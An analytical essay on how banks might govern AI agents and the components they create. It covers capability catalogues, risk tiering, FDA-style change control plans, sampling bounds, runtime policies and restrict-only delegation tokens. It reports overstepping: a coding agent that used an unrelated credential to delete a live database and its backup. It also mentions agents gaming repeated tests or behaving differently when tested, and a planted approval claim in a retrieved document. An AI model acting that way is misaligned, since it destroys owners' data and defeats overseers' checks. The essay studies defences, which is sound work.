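Szpruch and colleagues want banks to divide workflows into "capabilities", AI components that each carry out a defined and limited set of actions, and to test those. The definition of a capability covers the tools and data it may use, the rules it must follow and the evidence the bank needs to test and monitor it. A catalogue of capabilities serves as the inventory. If the bank tested each tool separately, it would have to repeat the test whenever somebody swapped one tool for another, and a tool that is harmless in one workflow can be dangerous in another. Testing every use of AI from scratch would be too slow. Szpruch and colleagues expect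 banks to need far fewer capabilities than uses, so most new uses would combine capabilities that the bank has already tested.

In the main example, which resembles the credit case, an agent prepares a credit memo using four capabilities: retrieving documents, calculating financial ratios, drafting the text and releasing the memo.

Most of the work comes before the agent runs. Model risk staff draw up the catalogue, and security staff decide what each capability may access. For each capability, the business unit then identifies the ways it could fail, builds tests for them and proposes pass marks, which the model risk staff challenge and approve. Next, the unit describes its planned use as a combination of capabilities and gives that use a risk tier. Finally, it tests the combination on ordinary and hostile inputs, because capabilities that work on their own can fail when combined.

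Once the agent is in use, software applies runtime checks, which are rules applied to an action at the moment the agent tries to take it. Szpruch and colleagues represent the workflow as a set of states *S*, a set of actions *Π* and a rule *δ* that gives the next state for each permitted action:

*δ* : *S* × *Π* → *S*

A state contains only what the checks need, such as whether a person has approved the memo. Each check is a function

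*f* : *S* × *Θ* → {0, 1}

where *Θ* is a set of thresholds fixed in advance. The function always gives the same answer for the same state and thresholds, and the language model plays no part in calculating it.

In the credit memo, for instance, the bank's policy rules out accounts more than 18 months old. An agent with this limit only in its prompt may still use 26-month-old accounts, but a date check blocks them. A calculator recomputes the ratios and catches an error that had turned a coverage ratio of 1.82 into a plausible 2.82. The agent can release the memo only from the state in which the system has logged a person's authenticated approval, because *δ* contains no release action in the state before that. If someone has planted a sentence in a retrieved document claiming that the credit committee has approved the loan, it doesn't change what the agent can do.

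The business unit monitors the results. The affected part goes back for testing and approval whenever a model, tool, prompt or memory changes or the agent is allowed to do more.

This design is convincing for dates, sums and approvals, but less so for judgements, since no calculation can settle whether a footnote hides debt. Some checks use scores between 0 and 1, such as confidence in a result, and a fixed threshold doesn't help much if the score is a poor estimate. Szpruch and colleagues illustrate the framework with examples but don't report testing it.

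This view also fits agent-made components less well than it fits the memo. The memo agent's four permitted actions don't include starting a subagent, writing a parser or training a classifier. A new capability needs a full evaluation, so the credit agent couldn't have trained its classifier until somebody had added training to the catalogue. Even then, the bank would have approved training classifiers in general, but not this particular classifier. Szpruch and colleagues don't discuss subagents that an agent starts on its own, so it is unclear whether each new prompt would count as a change that needs review.

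### One record for a classifier and a subagent

A bank could still try to give every component its own record. The table below does this, with invented details, for the classifier in the credit case and for a subagent that spent forty seconds looking into the borrower's lawsuits. The fields combine those PwC wants in a registry with the minimum that *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) recommends for smaller companies, plus a few that matter when an agent builds the component.

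| Field | Classifier | Forty-second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of corporate lending | Head of corporate lending, who has never heard of it |
| Creating agent | Credit report agent, session of 3 August 2026 | The same agent and session |
| Base model | A small open-weight language model, with its exact version | The parent agent's model, unchanged |
| Data | 2,400 old footnotes with analysts' labels, plus 600 kept back for testing | No training data of its own; it read eleven court filings |
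| Purpose | Flag footnotes in manufacturers' accounts that may hide debt, for an analyst to read | Summarise this borrower's pending lawsuits |
| Risk tier | High, because it informs lending decisions | Nobody had time to assign one |
| Validation date | 5 October 2026, by staff outside the lending unit | None; it finished before a test could start |
| Expiry | 5 April 2027, or sooner if accounting rules change | It had ended before anyone could set a date |

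Every field can be usefully filled in for the classifier. Other teams can learn from the purpose field not to use it on insurers, and an investigator can start from the data field. But validation took two months, within the one to three months that PwC gives as typical for risk models, while the agent finished the credit report in an hour. The loan officer would have to wait, do without the classifier or use it untested. Koch and Wellbrock also want both a business owner and a technical owner. No engineer built the classifier, so the technical owner would have to learn how it works from the agent's scripts.

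The harness could automatically fill in the subagent's creating agent, base model and purpose, which would be useful to an investigator. The owner field contains a name, but that person had no chance to influence anything the subagent did. The last three fields can't be filled in sensibly. Even a one-month validation would take about 65,000 times as long as the subagent existed.

A validator could run the same prompt a hundred times on old lawsuits and count how often the summary leaves out something important. That would be a worthwhile test of a combination of model, prompt and tools that the bank might use again, but it wouldn't establish whether this subagent's summary was right. The inventory fields that depend on somebody making a decision about the subagent don't work for it. The rest record where it came from, and they essentially make up a log entry.

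### Tiering

Supporters of the view can accept this and reply that a bank need not treat every component alike. Banks already sort models into risk tiers. Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, in *Model risk tiering*, found two main methods: decision trees, which work through a series of questions, and scorecards, which add up points for different risk factors. With tiers for agent-made components, a bank would list, test and approve fine-tuned models and lasting tools, but only log short-lived subagents and their prompts. In the credit case, this cuts full reviews from 42 to two, one for the classifier and one for the parser.

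Tiering would also save staff time. According to *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complain that they already spend scarce resources validating models of limited importance. The saving may still not be enough, because if the agent made a new classifier and parser for each of a thousand reports a year, it would generate two thousand full reviews.

Someone also has to assign the tiers. Szpruch and colleagues base them mainly on what a system has permission to do and how much harm a failure would cause. They then consider how independently the system works, how exposed it is to outside inputs and how easily the bank can reverse a mistake. They put drafting support in the lowest of their four tiers and credit decision support in the second highest, but a credit report is arguably both. The business unit proposes the tier, and model risk staff check its choice because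 the unit has a reason to prefer the lower one.

Neither group has time to do this for a component that an agent makes and uses within an hour. Letting the agent choose which components go through the process would let it exempt its own work from testing. The harness could instead apply a fixed rule, such as requiring the full process for any component that changes a model's weights, outlasts the session or can alter the bank's records. The harness has the information to apply that rule, but not to judge how much a component matters. For example, a subagent that looks up the borrower's address and one that decides which lawsuits are worth mentioning may have the same model, tools and lifespan.

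Such a rule would also encourage people to avoid it. An employee who doesn't want to wait two months for a classifier could have the agent write a prompt telling a subagent to flag the footnotes, and the subagent would only need a log line. GEPA's results suggest that a new prompt can matter as much as retraining, so the bank could end up with similar risk and much less testing.

Low-tier components can also add up to a high-tier risk. Suppose each of the twenty subagents has a 2% chance of missing something important. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a report contains at least one is

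1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The subagents run on the same model, so their mistakes probably aren't independent. Fewer reports would then contain a mistake, but the mistakes would be more alike. If the model tends to overlook guarantees to affiliates, it may do so in report after report, leaving the bank with many loans that share the same hidden weakness. No subagent, considered on its own, would justify a higher tier.

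The usual answer is to assess the whole system as well as its parts. Szpruch and colleagues assign tiers to uses, and PwC wants a separate ID for the assembled system. The consultancy iason (2026) summarises a paper that recommends governing the whole workflow and recording its subcomponents. *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, from the consultancy McKinsey, warns that giving each model a single tier may understate the risk when a bank uses it for several purposes.

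This seems right, but it makes it hard to insist on approving every component. If each component inherits the credit report's tier, all 42 are high-risk and tiering saves no work. If they don't, the bank approves the report-writing system and only logs most of what the system creates. The second option is more practical, but it means that the bank doesn't test every component.

Logs can still help if somebody looks for patterns in them. Szpruch and colleagues want banks to watch for "orchestration drift", a gradual change in how agents carry out their work even though no single run breaks a rule. For example, an agent might start to rely more heavily on one source, which a reviewer could see across thousands of log lines but not in a single record.

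### What banks say they do

Banks are moving towards listing AI, but less clearly towards testing it. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, ran a survey of model risk management before the April guidance. In it, 59% of respondents said their institutions list AI systems separately from other models, up from 14% in 2025. But 42% said they never validate the AI in those separate inventories, and another 38% said they do so only sometimes. ProSight's summary does not include the number of respondents, so part of the increase from 14% may come from a change in who answered.

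Banks are much more likely to validate AI systems that they class as models. ProSight found that 87% of institutions validate such systems at least sometimes, compared with 40% for AI systems classed as non-model tools. About 30% don't validate their lowest-risk models at all. Only 11% were using agentic AI, so these answers mostly describe how banks treat simpler systems.

McKinsey reports that fewer than 30% of European banks have brought generative and agentic AI into their model risk frameworks. About 32% have updated their definition of a model to cover generative AI's risks, but only 4% have built dedicated tools for validating generative AI. McKinsey sells advice on this and so has an interest in finding gaps, though its figures are broadly consistent with ProSight's.

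Finding a faulty component in an inventory is of limited use if a bank can't switch it off. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey of 230 US banking professionals by the vendor Wolters Kluwer. When asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risks, 34% chose procedures for shutting a model down and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators.

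Logging short-lived subagents is the least demanding part of the tiering proposal, and many banks aren't ready even for that. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* draws on the same Risk.net study of 44 banks. Roughly half keep logs but use them mainly for audits or for investigations after an incident. Only one bank, a specialist European lender, said it records and reviews every prompt and output of the generative models it uses.

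## The view that the creating process should be approved, not each product

A bank could instead approve the process an agent uses to make components, and then allow the components to be used without reviewing each one. The approval would cover a template, how far the agent may vary it, and the tests built into the process. In the credit case, model risk staff would never see the footnote classifier. They would have decided months earlier how an agent may train such classifiers and what score a classifier needs before the agent can use it.

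Under Szpruch and colleagues' framework, a bank could approve classifier training in general without approving any particular classifier. On this view, that is an advantage because the slow part of the review happens once, before anyone is waiting for a credit report.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed the idea furthest. A company that changes an AI device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the company describe such changes in advance in a "predetermined change control plan". If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) explains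 the three parts a plan should contain, and the August 2025 version keeps them.

The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. For each one, the company states whether people or software will make the change, how often, and whether it will be the same on every device. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. In the plan, the maker sets in advance how far sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software catches) may fall below the original device's.

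The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. The company sets the pass mark beforehand and compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If it compared new versions only with their predecessors, performance could slip a little with every update until the total loss was serious. When a version fails, the company records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

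The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the company makes all of them.

The FDA's examples also show how easily a change can fall outside a plan. If the retrained intensive care model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker can't add this to the device's stated uses without a new application, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. The maker of software that analyses skin lesions may extend it to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification, but may not extend it to a thermal camera or start offering it directly to patients. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, which its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the plan, so it also needs a new application.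 A company that departs from its plan can face seizure of the device or a court injunction.

A plan can even cover updates that software makes without human involvement, which is the closest the FDA comes to addressing components that agents create. The agency considers automatic updates more complex and suggests that companies limit what such updates can change.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The only change in the second was an added model that also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of whom work for the maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, who were not in the training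 data. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

Those gains could be due to chance, but the plan only required evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse, and the update passed easily. The researchers could show this because they had 300 patients with settled diagnoses, 95% of them backed by surgical tissue. Few banks have a test set that good for anything an agent makes.

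Few device makers use the plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 had one. The researchers called this a possible "missed opportunity" and suspected barriers that nobody has identified yet (Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). The public documents for more than a quarter of the plans also left out at least one element that the FDA recommends, so outsiders can't fully check what the agency agreed to.

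### Bank models that recalibrate themselves

Banks already do something similar with models that update their own numbers. A value-at-risk model estimates a loss that a trading desk should exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. Banks commonly re-estimate the model from a moving window of recent market data, so its output can change daily even if nobody changes the code. Validators approve the estimation method and don't review the model again each time the window moves. However, a new formula or a new type of risk generally counts as a model change.

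This works because the bank soon learns how well the model performs. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, supervisors count the trading days, out of 250, on which losses exceeded the model's 99% estimate. A sound model should produce two or three such days. Five or more can raise the bank's capital requirement, and if there are ten or more, supervisors presume the model is faulty.

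The April 2026 guidance can accommodate models like this because it bases the timing of validation partly on how often a model changes. But a trading desk learns its profit or loss every day, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a classifier missed some hidden debt. A bank that approves a process for making credit components therefore needs to rely much more on testing the components before use.

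### Templates in agent software

Software companies have begun to offer templates for agents, though these specify much less than an FDA plan does. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents accounts, called agent identities, that they use to log in to other systems. An organisation creates these accounts from an "agent identity blueprint", which Microsoft describes as a template that sets the security posture for all agents of a common kind. The organisation names an owner and a sponsor when it creates the blueprint. The blueprint also holds the credentials its agents use to log in, and permissions granted to the blueprint also apply to the agent identities made from it.

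A bank could approve a blueprint for agents that research lawsuits, give it read access to court filings, and let software issue accounts from it as needed. This would limit what those agents can access, but two of them could still have completely different prompts, and one could write a good summary while the other left out the largest claim. The blueprint covers a subagent individually only if the system gives each subagent its own identity. Otherwise, the subagent uses its parent's identity.

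Agents created from the same template also share its weaknesses. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can access every agent identity associated with it, including those in other organisations.

In Claude Code, an organisation's administrators can distribute approved subagent definitions, which take priority over a user's or project's definitions with the same name. If the bank distributes a "lawsuit-researcher", a project file with that name can't replace it, but Claude can still write a "lawsuit-researcher-2" and use that instead. Administrators can block particular types of subagent by name, but this doesn't help much when Claude can choose a new name. They can also block all subagents.

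Approving a subagent's definition does not fix its task prompt. When Claude Code runs without a user present, an organisation can add text to the end of the standing instructions of every subagent except forks. This ensures that those subagents receive an instruction, such as to report every guarantee to an affiliate, but not that they follow it.

An organisation can also limit its agents to models on an allowlist, and Claude Code has a stricter setting that runs every subagent on one model. These restrictions are useful because test results for one model may not hold for another. They apply only to the base model, though, so an agent with command-line access may still be able to train a classifier and run it as an ordinary program.

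### What a clean sample can establish

Under the FDA's plans, the company still tests every new version but doesn't have to file a new application for each one. No such test exists for many of the components that agents make. For example, no program can reliably determine whether a subagent's summary of a lawsuit leaves out the point that matters, so people would have to read some of the summaries and infer the quality of the rest.

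Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen components and find nothing wrong. If each component has a probability *p* of being bad, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large samples, this gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 clean samples, the bound is about 1%. The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the sample can't rule out 1,000 bad components in 100,000. The credit agent would make that many components in about 2,400 reports.

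To lower the bound to one in 10,000, reviewers would need 30,000 clean samples, which would take them 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. One bad component among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Reviewers also miss some bad components, and if they notice only half, 300 apparently clean samples support a bound of 2%.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the samples are independent. Suppose the 300 samples are all the subagents from 15 credit reports, and any problem in a report affects either all twenty of its subagents or none. The reviewers have then effectively checked only 15 independent samples, and the upper bound is 18%. Sampling one subagent from each of 300 reports would be better.

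The bank also needs a list from which to draw a random sample, so this view still requires records. Microsoft's tools make such a list harder to compile than it should be. One of Microsoft's main activity logs doesn't currently separate agents from other identities, and it shows their requests as those of applications or users. An organisation has to combine that log with sign-in records to tell which requests came from agents.

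Sampling is still useful. A 1% failure rate may be fine for summaries that an analyst will check against the filings, and a bank can sample more heavily where mistakes would cost more. But a small sample with no failures is weak evidence about the rare, expensive failures that a lender worries about most.

### Changes after approval

A sample of a process's output may not represent what the process produces later. If the bank approves its lawsuit subagents after reviewing 300 summaries about manufacturers and then starts lending to hospitals, the sample provides little evidence of how well the subagents handle malpractice claims. The process itself can also change. A vendor may update the underlying model, or a subagent may add a bad note to its memory file. FDA plans list what may change, and anything else must go back for review. A bank could similarly fix the model version and treat each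 edit to a memory file as a change to the process, but this would make memory much less useful.

Continued sampling would eventually catch many such changes. Suppose a sound process starts to produce bad components 1% of the time, and reviewers read one component in every hundred. On average, the agent would make 10,000 components, about 100 of them bad, before a reviewer read a bad one. The credit agent would make that many components over roughly 240 reports.

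An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. This problem hardly arises with a scan classifier like Fibresolve, which has no goal of passing, but the disguised data sources in PostTrainBench suggest that agents that train models do have an incentive to pass. Reviewers can reduce the problem by sampling from real work after the agent has finished it, since the agent can't know which components they will choose. Sampling doesn't help with the tests that a component must pass before use, and it doesn't show whether a tested agent's good behaviour carries over to the models it trains.

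### The range of a prompt

An FDA plan needs changes whose limits the company can specify beforehand, such as a minimum camera resolution or a permitted drop in sensitivity. A free-text prompt has no obvious equivalent. A limit on length wouldn't help, because adding "ignore guarantees to affiliates" takes only four words and could ruin a credit report. A list of banned phrases would miss the same instruction worded differently.

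The bank could use a template with blanks, such as "Summarise the pending lawsuits against [borrower] using [court records]". This limits what the prompt can contain, as long as the blanks accept only names and file locations. But it also stops the agent from passing on anything unusual, such as the sale of the borrower's property arm. The agent writes its own prompts largely so that it can adapt them to the case, and a tight template prevents this.

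Medical device regulators have faced a similar problem. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects to an EU proposal to adopt change control plans because these cover only changes that a company can anticipate when it applies, and companies often can't anticipate how innovative AI will change. The EU's AI Act already exempts predefined changes from a fresh assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that it doesn't specify how precisely a company must define the permitted range. A company could therefore define the range vaguely enough to exempt almost any change.

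The FDA (2026) asked in August for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper isn't guidance and contains 26 questions, including some about agents. The law firm Katten describes one of the paper's ideas, a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. This seems to suit agents better than a list of permitted changes, because regulators can assess what a system can do without predicting everything it might write. A bank could examine its credit agent in a similar way, but would probably have to repeat much of the examination whenever the vendor replaced the underlying model.

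### Where a process can be narrow enough

The case for approving a process is much better when the bank can fix the base model, the data and the tests. The footnote classifier comes close. A plan for it, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Footnote classifier |
|---|---|
| What the agent may change | The training settings, and which footnotes it selects from an approved pool |
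| What stays fixed | The exact version of the base model, the pool of 2,400 footnotes labelled by analysts, and the yes-or-no output |
| Test | 600 other footnotes that the agent can't read; the classifier must catch at least 90% of those that hide debt and wrongly flag at most 15% of the rest |
| If it fails | The harness logs the result and refuses to load the classifier |
| Outside the plan | Insurers' accounts, another base model, labels written by an AI, or use without an analyst |

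Validators might still need two months, but they would spend them reviewing the plan. After that, the agent could train a classifier and have it tested within the hour. A bank that produces a thousand reports a year would need one long review instead of a thousand. The parser could go through a similar process, in which the harness checks that the extracted figures add up to the totals in the accounts and that assets equal liabilities plus equity. Every parser would go through those checks, though they wouldn't catch every error.

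The test needs protection from repeated attempts. Suppose an inadequate classifier has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the agent trains ten of them and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

In practice, ten classifiers tested on the same 600 footnotes tend to make similar mistakes, so the chance is probably lower. But the agent can also learn from each score what does well on the test. The FDA asks companies that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. A bank could limit the number of attempts, tell the agent only whether it passed, and replace some of the test footnotes regularly.

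The bank also needs enough difficult examples. If only 60 of the 600 footnotes hide debt and a classifier catches 54 of them, it meets the 90% requirement, but the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 80% to 95%. Adding hundreds of harmless footnotes would hardly narrow that interval.

Even a well-designed plan of this kind covers only two of the 42 components in the credit case, the classifier and the parser. The plan lets the agent change so little about the classifier that the bank might reasonably ask why each report needs a new one. The bank could instead approve one classifier, reuse it, and retrain it when accounting rules or borrowers change, much as the makers of Fibresolve updated theirs.

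## The view that actions should be governed, whoever or whatever takes them

A bank can't specify every subagent and prompt in advance, so it could let the agent create anything, while the bank would control what those creations can do. On this view, nobody needs to know that a particular subagent exists, as long as no subagent can email customer data, change a loan record or release a credit report without meeting a condition when it tries to act.

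An accident at PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, shows the appeal of governing actions regardless of who or what takes them. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem in a test environment on 24 April and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent searched for a credential and found one in an unrelated file that gave it full access to the hosting provider's interface. It then deleted the company's live database and the backup in nine seconds.

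PocketOS knew which agent and model it was using and had written safety rules into the project's configuration, so an inventory entry would have changed nothing. Either a credential that worked only in the test environment or a confirmation step could have prevented the deletion.

### Evidence at the point of action

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) argues in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that institutions have long handled powerful people this way. For example, a doctor's prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for interactions with other drugs and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration. An independent authority vouches for each of these, and nobody supervises the doctor's reasoning to control prescriptions.

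In Salfeld-Nebgen's design for software, an agent plans freely but can't carry out actions the organisation has marked high-risk on its own. It must first declare such an action to a central program, the hub, which returns a random identifier for the request and a list of required evidence. The agent collects each piece of evidence from a separate service, which signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time so that the agent can't forge the answer, reuse it for another request or present it late. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If the request passes, the hub either takes the action itself or gives the agent narrow permission to take it. Otherwise, it refuses the request. The hub logs each decision with the evidence.

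Salfeld-Nebgen's example rule for deploying new software requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two approvals, no unresolved review comments and no serious known vulnerabilities. A bank could write a similar rule for releasing a credit report, based on the date, ratio and approval checks that Szpruch and colleagues' memo agent faces. The hub would apply the rule the same way to every subagent's request. Szpruch and colleagues want each capability tested beforehand, but this approach would not require that.

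The analogy with doctors only partly supports Salfeld-Nebgen's conclusion. Institutions control prescriptions, but they also train and license doctors, and a doctor must be registered to prescribe. The analogy therefore supports checking both the action and the person who takes it. Salfeld-Nebgen's software is also only a proof of concept, and Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that collecting evidence from several services may be too burdensome for routine actions.

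### A policy as a function

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the view a mathematical form. They define a policy *j* as a function

*π*ⱼ(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P*ᵢ is the list of steps it has completed so far, *s*\* is the action it proposes to take next, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that taking the action would violate the policy. The function must always give the same output for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision later.

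One of their policies is meant to stop data leaks. Each source of data has a sensitivity level. If the proposed action sends data outside the organisation, the policy returns

*σ*ₘₐₓ / *σ*꜀ₑᵢₗᵢₙ₉

which is the highest level the agent has read so far divided by the highest level on the scale. For any other action it returns 0. Suppose a bank uses a scale up to 4 and labels a borrower's unpublished accounts as 3. A subagent that has read only public court filings, at level 0, can email an outside property valuer with a score of 0. If it has read the accounts, the same email scores 0.75.

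A program called the policy engine combines the scores of all the policies:

*v*ᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *π*ⱼ)

If a second policy, which becomes stricter as a task gets longer, returns 0.2 for the email, the combined score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. Depending on thresholds the organisation chooses, the engine then allows the action, blocks it, or pauses the agent to add a warning or ask a person. Blocking every action would prevent all violations but also all useful work, so Kaptein and colleagues suggest maximising useful work while keeping expected violations below a fixed limit.

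Ordinary access control is a special case in which the decision depends only on who the agent is and what kind of action it proposes. It can forbid all emails, but it can't forbid only those sent after the agent has read the accounts. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes a violation less likely without preventing it.

The probabilities are the weakest part. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. The implementation they describe, made by a company where at least two of them work, treats the scores as rough measures of severity, and nobody has yet compared the scores with how often violations occur. The formula also lets minor concerns build up. If ten policies each return 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would have stopped.

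The framework also depends more on records than the view implies. Two of the example policies reject an agent that has no registered owner and purpose, or whose definition has changed since registration. A subagent that the credit agent defined ten seconds ago would fail both. The bank would have to either register subagents automatically or treat their actions as the registered parent's.

### Narrowing permissions down a chain

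Subagents complicate access control because each one gets its permissions from another agent. The usual principle is that a child's rights are at most its parent's. If *G*₀ is what the bank grants the first agent, and each agent in a chain makes a further grant to the next, the rights of the last agent are the intersection of all the grants:

*R*ₙ = *G*₀ ∩ *G*₁ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ

The table applies this to a chain in the credit case.

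| Grant | Actions in the grant | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank to credit agent | Read court filings, read customer records, send email | All three |
| Credit agent to lawsuit subagent | Read court filings, read customer records | Read court filings, read customer records |
| Lawsuit subagent to its own helper | Read court filings, send email | Read court filings |

The helper can't send email, even though its parent included email in the grant, because the parent didn't have that right to pass on. The bank therefore doesn't have to trust the agents to write sensible grants, since a careless grant may give a helper more than it needs but never more than its parent has.

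*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) extends the rule in two ways. Prohibitions accumulate down the chain, so a child inherits all of its parent's. Limits on totals also carry over. If the bank allows three irreversible actions per task and the parent has already taken two, only one remains for the parent and its children combined. Software outside the model does these calculations, so nothing an agent writes can alter them.

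The intersection never grows, but it may stay the same. If each agent passes on everything it has, as Claude Code does by default with most tools, the last subagent in the chain is as powerful as the first.

One way to enforce narrowing is to give each agent a token, a piece of data that it presents with every request, and to design the token so that a holder can add restrictions but not remove them. Macaroons, which date from 2014, do this with a keyed hash *H*, a function that turns a secret key and some text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The service that issues the token computes the first code from its secret key *k* and an identifier. Each new restriction *c*ᵢ then produces a new code from the previous one:

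*h*₀ = *H*(*k*, identifier), *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The token contains the restrictions and only the latest code. Anyone who holds it can add a restriction, because they have the code they need to compute the next one. To remove a restriction they would need an earlier code, which they can't work out from the later one. When the agent presents the token, the service uses *k* to recompute the whole series and rejects the token if the final code doesn't match. *CAPMAS* (2026) gives an example in which two agents add restrictions without having to contact the issuer. The first limits its token to one set of project data and passes it to the second, which makes it read-only before passing it to a third agent.

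Any service that can check a macaroon has the secret key and so could also forge one. Biscuit, a newer format, avoids this with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the key's owner can make. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) builds an identity system for agents on Biscuit. Each agent that delegates work adds a signed block stating who is delegating to whom, for what purpose and with which rights, and a block that would widen the rights fails the check. Checking a token took less than a millisecond, even with five delegations.

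Each time an agent uses a token, *AgentCap* (2026) rechecks every link and whether anyone has revoked it. If the bank revokes the credit agent's token, all of its subagents' tokens stop working too, without anyone having to find them.

These schemes limit an agent only if it can't get a stronger token. The PocketOS agent found one in a file, and a subagent could find its parent's in the same way. Ordinary software faults can also undo the narrowing. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports one in a commercial AI platform. When the software failed to confine a user's session to a particular workspace, it silently continued with wider access. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead.

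### Products and standards

Most current products do much less than this. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services can restrict which kinds of tool an agent uses. However, the service that receives a request can identify the agent but not what the person behind it delegated. The cloud services also don't take into account what the agent did earlier in the task. Developers of newer products are trying to bring these controls together. In September, Jadhav (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* on a platform that combines runtime controls with optional hardware monitoring of agents' identity, authority and access.

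Many of these systems rely on OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. Under OAuth, an agent can't narrow the access a token grants, so it has to ask the issuing server for a new token each time it delegates. One credit report would require at least twenty such requests. An extension can record who is acting for whom, but Muruaga points out that this record doesn't narrow the rights being delegated.

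The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several drafts about agents. When Prakash reviewed them in March, none both let a token's holder narrow its authority and recorded the results. One draft links an agent's identity to its owner's but covers only two parties. Another passes the original user's identity from service to service but gives each service the same authority as the one before. A third still had the placeholder "TODO Security" in its section on authorisation.

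The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues listed OAuth and several other existing standards that NIST might apply to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). They also asked the public how to give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. According to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Organisations that answered a separate NIST request agreed that the agency's existing identity guidelines provide a foundation for agents but are incomplete, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

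Booth (2026) added a set of design principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NCCoE is still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which doesn't yet offer the practical guide that NIST plans to produce. A bank that wants restrict-only tokens today has to choose among research designs and build much of the system itself.

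### Two permitted siblings and one leak

Narrowing rights down a chain of agents does not prevent some failures that happen across its branches. Suppose the credit agent starts one subagent that may read customer records and another that may send email. The first looks up the borrower's directors, who also have personal accounts at the bank, and returns a summary that mentions one director's debts. The credit agent then asks the second subagent to email some questions to an outside property valuer, and includes the summary in the prompt. The second subagent puts the debts in the email as background. The bank has leaked a customer's personal data, although each subagent stayed within its rights and nobody intended any harm.

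Both subagents have narrow permissions, but together they can read customer records and send email. Rights shrink by intersection down a chain of delegation, while siblings acting together have the union of their rights. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out that a ceiling on a subagent's permissions limits what it can obtain for itself but not what it can learn from its parent.

A policy that checks one agent at a time will miss this. Kaptein and colleagues' leak policy returns 0 for the first subagent, because it sends nothing out, and 0 for the second, because its own history includes no reading of sensitive data. If the policy covers the whole tree of agents working on the report, and customer records have the top sensitivity level, 4, then the highest level in their combined history is 4, so the email scores 1 and the engine can block it.

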